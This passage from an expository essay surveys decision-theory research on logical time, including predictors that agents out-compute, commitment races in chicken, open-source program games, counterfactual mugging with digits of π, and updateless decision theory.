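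But Fallenstein also explains how to turn each kind of counterfactual into the other. Given a good method for observers, a designer can write an agent that judges its own actions by that method. If the observer is right that crossing the troll's bridge would yield 10, the agent is wrong to believe that the same action would yield −10, and it would do better to adopt the observer's method. Conversely, Fallenstein turns the proof-searching agent's reasoning into a test for observers. Under this test, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action.

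For the program that always outputs Low, PA refutes every other output, so the test returns "don't know" for what High would have earned. This is better than returning a false payoff. The test also returns "don't know" if PA cannot settle which outcome an action implies.

Fallenstein warns that the test still gives wrong answers in some cases, such as Troll Bridge. PA proves that crossing implies −10. PA does not prove that the agent wades, because the agent would respond to such a proof by crossing, and PA would then be inconsistent. Both of the test's conditions hold, so even a third-person observer who uses it wrongly reports that the bridge would have exploded.

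Observers can also disagree about what to change. Fallenstein distinguishes whether another agent would have done better from whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. She used the first question in an earlier theorem because it is easier to analyse, but thinks people care about the second. In Troll Bridge, an observer can answer the first question by replacing the agent with a program that always crosses. With the shortcut predictor, the answer depends on whether the new program also replaces the one the predictor examined, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers were disputing.

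The distinction therefore gives each side a legitimate question but does not settle which answers are correct. It also identifies a gap in nonrealism. A designer who compares two decision procedures has to say that one of them chose badly, and Taylor found such third-person judgements difficult to make on a nonrealist view.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that third-person judgements seem easy because whoever sets up a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. To write down the problem of the two notes, one describes the world with a gap where the agent goes, then tries different agents in the gap. An agent inside the world observes no such gap, only a world that contains it and whatever else resembles it.

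They consider whether this means that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, and reply that calling counterfactuals subjective does not dissolve the mystery. A theory should still explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions. People asked what would happen if they took the $5 instead of the $10 may give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind, but they still see that taking the $5 would be worse, and they take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about the $10 and take the $5. If both predictions are inventions, a subjective theory still has to explain why one kind of agent reliably takes the $10.

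## When a predictor or rival follows a different order

If an agent's order among logical facts depends on what that agent can work out, two reasoners who meet may put the same facts in opposite orders. A predictor and the agent it examines can differ in this way even when neither makes a mistake, and the agent can lose nearly all of its winnings as a result.

### An agent that out-computes its predictor

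Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power makes the agent poorer. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute, rather than running the agent's program. The agent can compute far more than the predictor, enough to run the predictor's entire program before choosing.

Suppose the agent works out the predictor's forecast before choosing. The forecast is now a proved fact, so its probability stays at 1 whichever action the agent supposes. If the forecast is "one box", taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because it only needs to know that the agent will work out the forecast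 and then hold it fixed. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simple program that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of the problem. One party reasons in PA and has an oracle for everything PA proves. The other reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only for proofs up to some length N. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. Like the agent Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent here works down from the best payoff, $1,001,000, and takes the first action that provably yields the payoff it is checking.

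The model depends on a lemma about programs that output 1 or 2. If ZFC can quickly prove that such a program will stop within N steps, then ZFC also has a short proof, of length about log N, that the program outputs 1 exactly when PA proves that it does. If the program outputs 1, PA can prove this by retracing the run. If PA proves that the program outputs 1, ZFC can conclude that it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.

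When the agent has ZFC and the predictor has the oracle for PA, the agent can prove, by the lemma, that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and gets the money.

If the two parties exchange systems, the agent does much worse:

1. The lemma now applies to the predictor, so ZFC proves that the predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that it does.
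2. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent checks for this payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that either action yields more. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all of this quickly. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

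A commenter on the post pointed out that this agent does not know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes might be right given what it knows. The commenter still worried that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. Eisenstat had a similar worry about his own counterexample.

The result also holds for other pairs of systems. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* reaches the same two outcomes when both parties have oracles, and mentions a finite version in which both have limited searches but one can search much further.

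### Two dimensions of logical time

Demski explains such cases by giving logical time two dimensions, length of proof and strength of logic. In his theorem-prover model, a predictor with a stronger logic can find a shorter proof of a fact about the agent, and so can prove it before the agent could with its own logic.

Suppose, with invented lengths, that the two logics need this many lines:

| | Proof of the agent's choice | Proof of the forecast |
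|---|---|---|
| **PA** | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| **ZFC** | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The forecast comes first in PA's order, so the agent holds it fixed and takes both boxes. ZFC's order puts the choice first and lets the forecast vary with it, which favours one box. An agent that reasons in PA cannot see that the two orders form a circle. As far as it can tell, the forecast has a short proof and so comes before anything the agent could influence. Demski points out that an outside observer can recognize the circle and see that agents who act as if they control the predictor could earn more.

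Combining length and strength into one partial order does not help. The agent is later in length, because its oracle gives it access to arbitrarily long proofs, but the predictor is later in strength, so neither is later overall. The agent's choice and the forecast would then be unordered, like the choice and a distant digit of π, even though the agent and the predictor can each work out what the other does.

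### Merging the dimensions

Demski argues that logical induction merges the two dimensions, computing time and the strength of the axioms. A logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict, so more computing time has roughly the same effect as stronger axioms. Computing time alone can then measure how late a reasoner is in logical time.

Mutual prediction is still possible on this single scale. An inductor that has run for only a short time can forecast a much later agent from what similar agents do in similar situations, if the later agent has settled into a reliable pattern. But the forecast can always be wrong, because the early inductor has not run the computation it is forecasting. The later agent's actual choice therefore adds a little information, which Demski thinks is enough to break the circularity. He treats the case with PA and ZFC as an extreme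 version of this, since a predictor that adopts stronger axioms also takes a risk that they might introduce a contradiction.

This claim about fallibility is plausible if it concerns what a reasoner can be certain of, but less so if it concerns how often predictions fail. For example, a shortened predictor that provably agrees with the agent never runs the agent's full program, yet it is never wrong if the proof system is sound.

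The merger also doesn't give everybody the same order, because it describes only what inductors learn eventually. Their prices may still differ on the day an agent has to act, and no fixed number of days of one inductor's progress corresponds to a day of another's.

Even a shared order would not help the agent in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast would still come early and the choice late, which is the order that led the agent to take both boxes. If an early predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that chooses late enough to know the forecast still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The 1% error rate prevents a contradiction, but agents that take one box still earn far more on average, as in the original problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* avoids this loss by using an early inductor's beliefs to choose a policy, while the agent still knows little enough to treat the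 forecast as correlated with its policy.

### A single game as one round of many

Demski claims that all games are repeated games in logical time. For him, the earlier rounds are the smaller games an agent studies, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. He concludes that an agent can use strategies for repeated play even in a game it plays only once.

One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. To apply it to a single prisoner's dilemma, let round n be the game between versions of the players that have thought for n seconds, and suppose the real players think for 1,000 seconds. If both use tit-for-tat, their zero-second versions cooperate. The one-second versions copy them, and so on up to the real players. With the payoffs from the twin's dilemma, each gets $1,000,000. Against a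 program that always defects, only the agent's zero-second version cooperates. The real agent defects and gets $1,000, so the zero-second version's cooperation doesn't reduce its payoff.

The analogy with a repeated game is weakest in the real game. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who defects risks retaliation in later rounds. Here, a player could cooperate in all the imagined rounds, defect in the real one, and receive $1,001,000. A version of the opponent that had thought for 1,001 seconds would retaliate, but nobody pays out on that round. Cooperation therefore requires players that consider more than the gain from one decision, for example by choosing a single strategy for every round.

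Agents that use logical inductors in the usual way do not do this. They learn from earlier games but consider only the payoff of the current decision. Demski finds it paradoxical that they do worse even on that decision as a result. Roughly speaking, these agents converge to correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of moves. If a mediator picked a combination at random from this distribution, which everyone knows, and told each player only their own move, no player could expect to gain by disobeying.

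Much simpler learners reach the same kind of outcome. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell studied players who switch moves with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having used other moves in the past. They proved that the frequencies of the players' joint moves converge to the set of correlated equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, this set contains only mutual defection, because a player told by a mediator to cooperate gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other player has been told. Both therefore defect and get $1,000 each.

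*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts an earlier proof about learners to logical inductors of similar strength. The proof assumes that, in the long run, a player's move does not change the probabilities it assigns to the other players' moves. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved this assumption in a nontrivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. The question matters for the twin's dilemma, where each player's move is evidence about the other's.

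The assumption can fail when one inductor has far more computing power than another. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The weaker player wins if the coins differ, but also gets a tiny prize if both show heads. Without prediction, both would randomize with roughly even odds in equilibrium. But the stronger player can simulate which move the weaker one values most and match it, except on the rare days when the weaker player explores. The weaker player therefore learns to show heads almost every time and collect the tiny prize. As far as the weaker player can tell, the stronger player's move depends on its own, and the result is not a correlated equilibrium.

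Agents that looked beyond a single decision would have a different problem, because repeated games have too many equilibria. By the folk theorem, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome, since players can punish each other for departing from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can settle into steady cooperation or nearly constant defection. Demski follows Yoav Shoham and colleagues in tracing the difficulty to a conflict between learning and teaching. A good strategy has to respond to the other player and give that player reasons to behave well, and it is hard to say what doing both at once would mean.

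Repeating the repeated game does not solve this problem, because that only makes a longer repeated game. One commenter on Demski's post suggested learning from repeated play without letting strategies depend on past rounds. Demski replied that the learning method would still depend on them. In the game of chicken, a player using it could test whether going straight teaches the other player to swerve. Another commenter, JenniferRM, suggested imagining many players with different naive assumptions, working out how they would fare against each other, and then playing the real game with the assumptions that did best, but did not think this was close to optimal.

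### Chicken and the race to commit

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives invented payoffs, with this driver's payoff first:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **This driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **This driver goes straight** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Demski describes two agents who try to predict each other as competing to be later in logical time. Being later lets a player win the coin game. In chicken, being later can make a driver lose, so in a sense a driver wants to be earlier. A driver who works out that the other will go straight does best to swerve, losing 10 instead of 100. The other driver gains 10 by being predictable and does not need to predict anything.

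Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this incentive can lead to disaster. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences gives in to any credible commitment it learns about. Other agents therefore gain by making commitments before it does, as when a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. "Before" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others on its own subjective timeline, not to clock time. As it learns, each agent adapts to the commitments it knows about so far.

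Two drivers cannot each commit before the other on a shared clock, but they can on separate timelines, where each may commit before learning anything about the other. Both then go straight and lose 100. Neither driver's learning order contains a circle, but no single order fits both, because each driver treats their own commitment as the fact the other will respond to.

Agents can reach such a result without trying to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

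Suppose two sides must divide $100, and one of them can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each side $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of the most it could use, which is $66.67 for the side that could use the full $100 and $33.33 for the other. If each side has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands total $116.67. Each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in a conflict neither wanted.

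Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this and choose better commitments, because they have an incentive to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. He holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. The incentive depends on rivals who look for commitments and give in to them. A rival that ignores commitments made to exploit it removes the reason to race, but it has to adopt this policy early enough for others to take it into account.

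Drivers who learn from repeated play may do better. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes an inductor with a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and an opponent with a similar trader for odd-numbered days. Each driver learns to swerve when the other is likely to go straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver who experiments by going straight on the wrong day crashes. This is only a sketch of how superstition could produce a stable correlated equilibrium.

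With the payoffs in the table, drivers who take turns average 0. If they instead randomized independently, in equilibrium each would go straight 10% of the time, crash in 1% of games, and lose 1 on average.

### When agents have reason to share an order

The drivers can take turns because both know what day it is, but logical time has no public calendar, so dranorter asks when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of it. If Ekman and the hitchhiker he has caught lying used the same notion of logical time and knew it, the hitchhiker could prove having learned from the earlier lie much as people prove they remember a real event, for example by mentioning a trivial detail or giving an agreed signal. But agents may be unable to imagine the same repeated version of their game, or may have no incentive to.

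The payoffs in these games suggest part of an answer. A hitchhiker who will really pay and a driver who wants the $1,000 both benefit from a notion of logical time that makes the promise believable. In the coin game, neither player has much reason to help the other predict its move. In chicken, each driver prefers an order that puts its own commitment first, but the driver who swerves loses only 10, compared with 100 if both act on incompatible orders. So both have reason to accept a common order, though they disagree about which one.

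An order that agents adopted for these reasons would be a convention, like driving on the left. Everybody could share it even if it didn't describe any dependence in mathematics. The payoffs would not determine which convention to use, since the drivers could swap their odd and even days and do equally well. Agents that have never met would still need some way to arrive at the same convention.

### Programs that read each other's code

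The later idea of strategic time allows decisions to depend on each other in a circle instead of requiring a common order. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* classifies decisions by what each player can know when choosing. For two decisions A and B, there are four possibilities: neither can depend on the other, only B can depend on A, only A can depend on B, or each can depend on the other. The post calls the last case a strategic time loop, and it can arise when programs read each other's code while they run.

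Demski sees a similar loop in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's move is a best reply to the other's. But in the account of strategic time, each program in a loop has information about what the other will do and acts on it, while players in a Nash equilibrium need not have such information when they choose. This is how two FairBots can cooperate, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

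Whether a loop exists depends on what the programs can read and compute, so this part of strategic time need not be relative to either player's beliefs. The predictor and the agent that out-computes it are in a loop, but the agent loses money because it treats the predictor as moving first. However, strategic time relates only decisions to each other. It does not determine whether a choice could affect a digit of π, or what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give.

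A loop may also have several consistent outcomes. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots could consistently both cooperate or both defect, as could two FairBots. By Löb's theorem, each RaifBot proves that the other defects, so both defect. The outcome depends on which prediction the programs try to prove, so the post concludes that a designer cannot fully separate a program's beliefs from its goals. It proposes a module that takes a list of acceptable outputs for the other program, ranked by desirability, and looks for a proof that the program will produce the best one possible.

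Such a list works well when the players prefer the same outcome, as FairBots do. In chicken, each driver most wants the other to swerve. Consider a cautious program that goes straight only if PA proves that the other swerves, and a bold program that goes straight unless PA proves that the other goes straight. Solving their equations in stages, as for the FairBots, gives these results with the payoffs above:

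| Programs | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two cautious programs | Both swerve | 0 each |
| Two bold programs | Both go straight | −100 each |
| One of each | The cautious program goes straight and the bold one swerves | 10 for the cautious program, −10 for the bold one |

The last result may seem backwards. The cautious program goes straight if PA proves that the bold one swerves, and the bold program swerves if PA proves that the cautious one goes straight. Löb's theorem guarantees both proofs, just as it does for two FairBots, so the cautious program goes straight and the bold one swerves. But a program that ignores its opponent's code and always goes straight gains 10 against either of them. Designers can therefore still race to commit even when their programs read each other's code, and if both submit the program that always goes straight, both lose 100.

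## Choosing the stage of learning from which to decide

In the game of chicken, each driver tries to commit first because a rival who learns of the commitment will adapt to it. An agent without a rival can also lose by learning, if it works out some mathematics that it would have done better to ignore. If the order among logical facts is the order in which the agent learns them, a designer has to pick a point in that order, and the agent then chooses its policy using only what it has learned by that point.

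### A bet on a digit of π

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even.

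Before working out the digit, the agent gives even and odd a 50% chance each. A policy of paying when asked is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the agent works out that the digit is even, it can no longer receive the $10,000, and paying loses $100.

Between these stages, the value of the policy depends on the probability p that the agent gives to an even digit. It equals $10,000 × (1 − p) − $100 × p:

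| Probability of an even digit | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.9 | $910 |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| 1 | −$100 |

An agent will pay if it decides from a stage where p is below about 0.99, and refuse if it decides from a later stage. A smaller prize lowers this threshold. If the predictor offered $150, the agent would pay only from stages where p was below 0.6.

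*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the resulting conflict. An agent that cannot compute the digit should pay, and an agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the less capable agent had to write the more capable one's code, it would write an agent that pays. A designer may be in the less capable agent's position. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the designer has to fix the algorithm before anyone can compute the digit, and probably wants the algorithm to pay even if someone later shows it a proof of the digit's value.

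Paying in this case requires logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without first updating on the outputs of certain computations. With a coin, an updateless agent can take the point of view it had before the toss. A digit of π could never have been different, so the only earlier point of view is that of some particular reasoner who had not yet worked it out.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

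Agents that use logical inductors in the usual way fail at problems of this kind. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which a predictor can compute much more than the agent but does not know a bit, b, that the agent knows. The agent can take $5 or $10. When b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 when b is 0.

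Suppose the reward is $1,000 and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that takes the $5 whenever b is 0 and the $10 otherwise averages $507.50, while one that always takes the $10 averages $10. But whenever b is 0, the agent knows that no reward is coming and that $10 is more than $5. Repeating the game doesn't teach it to take the $5, because in those rounds it never sees that choice lead to a reward.

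Policy selection avoids this by having the agent choose before it knows the bit. In *Predictable Exploration*, the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy specifies an action for each set of prices the inductor might reach after running much longer. The agent then runs the inductor for that longer time and follows the policy.

Suppose the early stage is day 20, the late stage is day 1,000, and on day 20 the inductor gives the digit of π a 50% chance of being even. On day 20, the agent chooses to pay in the mugging regardless of the later prices. In a quiz with a prize for naming the digit's parity, it chooses to give whichever answer the later prices favour. The agent can use late knowledge, but only in ways that looked good on day 20.

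Policy selection also helps the agent that can out-compute its predictor in Newcomb's problem. If on day 20 it gives the forecast a 90% chance of matching whatever policy it chooses, it values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* counts this as an improvement on earlier proposals, which gave up good behaviour in games to get the same result, but calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

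Deciding from an early stage works only if the agent has learned by then that the predictor is reliable but has not yet learned whether the digit is even. An inductor's first prices are close to arbitrary. Suppose that on day 2 the agent thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, but gives only a 0.5% chance that the predictor would pay an agent with a policy of paying. That policy is then worth 0.5 × 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or −$25, so the agent refuses. By day 500, it may have learned both that the predictor is reliable and that the digit is even, in which case it again refuses.

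*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* leaves open whether there is a principled way to avoid both mistakes. An agent that has to act on day n uses an early day, f(n). In a comment, Richard Ngo suggested starting from the even earlier day f(f(n)). If f is the square root and n is 10,000, f(n) is day 100 and f(f(n)) is day 10. Adding stages lets the agent decide how to decide, but *Predictable Exploration* notes that the designer must still choose the earliest stage to trust. There may also be no day that suits every problem, since the inductor may settle the digit in one problem before it learns how the predictor in another works.

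### A prior that already contains π

One could start from a reasoner that has never seen any theorems, instead of looking for the right early day. *Universal Inductors* defines such a reasoner, called a universal inductor, which assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and behaves like a logical inductor that receives no theorems. One attempt at an updateless agent uses a universal inductor to choose a policy for responding to whatever theorems the agent might later receive. Since the agent starts with no theorems, it seems to be uncertain about every digit of π.

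The attempt fails because the digits of π form a simple sequence. Suppose a prior gives each string a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the shortest program for π takes 200 bits. A program that prints π with one distant digit changed must also specify which digit to change, so it might take 240. The true sequence then has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of the altered one. Sufficiently advanced universal inductors similarly give more weight to simple strings. After seeing enough early digits, the agent is nearly certain of the distant one, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic.

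A universal inductor is uncertain about which sequence it is observing, but the mugging requires uncertainty about the output of a known calculation, so withholding theorems is not enough to make an agent logically updateless. A very early stage of the inductor would still be uncertain about the digit, but using it would again require choosing a stage.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, examines what such an agent does in the mugging. If the digit is really even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is really odd, the agent expects never to have to pay, so it can adopt a policy of paying whenever someone tells it that the digit is even. If the predictor accepts this policy, the agent gets $10,000.

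Whether the predictor accepts it depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would have done. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised this objection. If the digit is odd, an agent that checked it would find that it was odd, so "what would the agent do if it had verified that the digit was even?" has no clear answer. The predictor could simply tell a simulated agent that the digit is even, or it could also tamper with the simulated agent's own calculation:

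| | Agent that always pays | Agent that works out the digit and refuses if it finds it even |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit even** | −$100 | $0 |
| **Digit odd, predictor only misinforms the simulation** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Digit odd, predictor also alters the simulation's calculation** | $10,000 | $0 |

With misinformation alone, the agent that calculates gets more on average, $5,000 against $4,950. If the predictor also alters the calculation, that agent gets nothing.

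Altering the calculation consistently is very hard. A universal inductor's traders may compute π by well-known methods, by methods nobody has invented yet, by random sampling, or in encrypted form. Some may check their own work and report an error if a bit changes. To make all of them agree that the digit is even, the predictor would have to change other facts their methods rely on, then the facts connected to those, and so on through all of mathematics.

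If the predictor changes only the calculations it can recognize, the result depends on irrelevant details. Suppose the digit is odd and two inductors both assign that a high probability. In one, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods the predictor cannot recognize, so the simulation detects the test and pays. In the other, the predictor can alter the traders' calculations, so the simulation refuses. The agents receive different amounts only because they reached the same belief by different methods. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, and that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

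This is a good reason to doubt that there is one correct answer to what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. But the designer's problem remains, because a predictor that runs a particular test will pay according to the result, however arbitrary the test is.

### Updating on what the predictor holds fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also suggests how much an agent should learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose that in a mugging, a predictor pays $2 if a random bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. The agent can first look at an auxiliary bit, which matches the random bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents. If the agent looks first and pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1, it gets 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or 62.5 cents.

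So the agent should look if the predictor holds the auxiliary bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If the predictor instead imagines both bits being different, the agent should choose its policy before looking. More generally, the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed and then choose a policy for the rest.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, reach a similar conclusion with a biased coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The agent watches some demonstration tosses, then the predictor tosses the coin once more, asking for $10 on heads and offering $100 on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw, the agent should pay when it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. After ten demonstration tosses that all land heads, for example,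 that chance is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the demonstration and pay.

This rule bases the choice of stage on the problem rather than on an arbitrary number of days, and it seems to be the best answer available when the agent knows how the predictor works. It is harder to apply to mathematics, since there may be no clear way to change one digit while holding other facts fixed. The agent also needs to find out what the predictor holds fixed without learning too much.

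### Learning and its costs

Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, argues that no general method can avoid this difficulty. Learning a digit of π helps an agent when the digit is useful. But if the agent's later actions depend on the digit, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. The same trade-off applies to every other fact the agent might learn.

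An agent that knew exactly which situations it would face could avoid the trade-off. If a quiz were the only place where the digit would be useful, the agent could commit to using it there and ignoring it everywhere else. In practice, an agent rarely knows this. It also cannot learn everything and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Learning includes thinking as well as observing, so a driver in a game of chicken may become easier to exploit by working out the other driver's incentives.

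Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent does not need to avoid information. On his view, it learns by responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Its knowledge then does not stop it from cooperating with other possible versions of itself, so it has to remain ignorant only if another agent punishes it for knowing something.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as frightened. He said the trade-off is over whether to let future actions depend on a piece of information. No rule settles this independently of an agent's beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that work badly together.

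Yudkowsky is right that a policy can use knowledge, as the quiz example shows. But his reply assumes that the past self has already judged which responses would be good. The past self can plan for both heads and tails without knowing how a coin will land. With a mathematical fact, however, working out a good plan may require much of the calculation that would reveal the fact, so the designer still has to specify how much calculation comes before the plan.

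### Agents that keep their own decision rule

A designer might hope that an agent would correct a badly chosen stage by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues study when an agent is not motivated to rewrite itself. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it.

Their results concern two versions of updateless decision theory, both due to Wei Dai. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses only a response to its current situation, picking the one that is best according to its prior. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button in each of two rounds. It is told which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 picks green for both rounds. UDT 1.0 presses red if its prior probability of pressing red in the other round is above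 two-thirds.

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes rewriting its own code then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without rewriting anything. For example, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits instead of actually doing so. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy because the agent chooses its whole policy in advance and never has to trust any later reasoning.

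UDT 1.0 does have to trust its later choices. One theorem assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. This rules out cases like the red and green buttons, but Demski and colleagues call the assumption unjustifiable. Another theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons, and allows only self-modifications that change a single response and do not trigger further ones. The argument runs as follows:

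1. Forcing a particular response in some other situation is worth the same as an outwardly identical action now, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available pair, made up of an ordinary action now and some response in the other situation.
3. The agent expects at least as much if its response there is whichever one belongs to the best pair, even if it doesn't know which response that is.
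4. The agent is certain that its own decision rule would choose that response.
5. The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much to it as modifying itself.

The third step is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They present all these results as sketches.

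Every step also uses the same fixed prior. An agent whose prior contains an early mistake about mathematics could satisfy all the assumptions and still keep its decision rule, because it judges any change by that prior. These theorems therefore give some reason to expect an updateless agent to stick with the stage its designer chose, which makes a bad choice more serious.

Demski and colleagues call a logical inductor's early prior "terrible" and want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. Building such an agent from a logical inductor is difficult because the agent's knowledge consists of all its current beliefs, so a policy must specify an action for each complete set of beliefs the agent might reach. On any day, the inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any of the priced sentences.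 Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these and some further rules would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible, but have not proved it.

### A bounded algorithm

Choosing a complete policy also takes far too much computation. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions before each one. It might have to act in any of 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. *UDT1.01* adds that UDT 1.1 relies on a prior that already contains all the information about how the world responds to each policy. An agent that never updates therefore still needs a large amount of knowledge, which somebody has to supply at the start.

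No algorithm can do well in every possible environment, because an environment could reward one arbitrary policy and punish all the others. Diffractor therefore assumes that the probability of each observation varies linearly with the agent's probabilities of taking each action. In the example, this reduces the description of the environment to about two million numbers. If the agent tracks only how each action affects its expected payoff, about two thousand may be enough. A person can likewise judge that keeping secrets usually helps without working out every situation in which it does.

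*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* proposes that an agent rely on the latest version of itself that could still have made a commitment and had not yet seen its effects. Waiting is usually better, since the agent can then match its action to what it has learned, but committing now can be better when an opponent can see the commitment and cannot predict what the agent would do later. Versions earlier than the chosen one would have preferred to wait for more information, and later ones would regard the matter as settled.

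For ordinary effects on the future, this means using the agent's current beliefs. Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city, would use the beliefs it had in the desert. In the mugging, the agent would use the beliefs it had just before it learned the outcome. The rule lets the agent break an earlier commitment if the stakes turn out to be much higher than it had expected.

This is the most precise answer to when to decide, but it is less precise for mathematics than for coins. A coin lands at a definite moment, while an inductor's price for an even digit may rise from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 0.999. If the prize is $10,000, it makes little difference which of the first three prices counts as not knowing the digit, but if the prize is $150, the decision changes once the price passes 0.6.

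Diffractor reports that they did not quite succeed in turning the theory into an algorithm with useful guarantees, and they could not yet combine it with a logical inductor. The sequence was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but it lists only the first five.

### How far back to go

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* questions whether agents should rely on their earlier beliefs in this way. Bayesian reasoning requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other and with what it later observes. A mistaken prior usually does limited harm, because evidence corrects it. But an updateless agent keeps using its prior to choose policies, so a mistake in the prior can affect its decisions indefinitely.

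The post reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go. On the strongest view, it should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, because somebody may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent knew nothing about the universe except perhaps what it could work out by pure reason. If it also goes back to its earlier beliefs about mathematics, an early mathematical error may lead it to follow a bad strategy forever.

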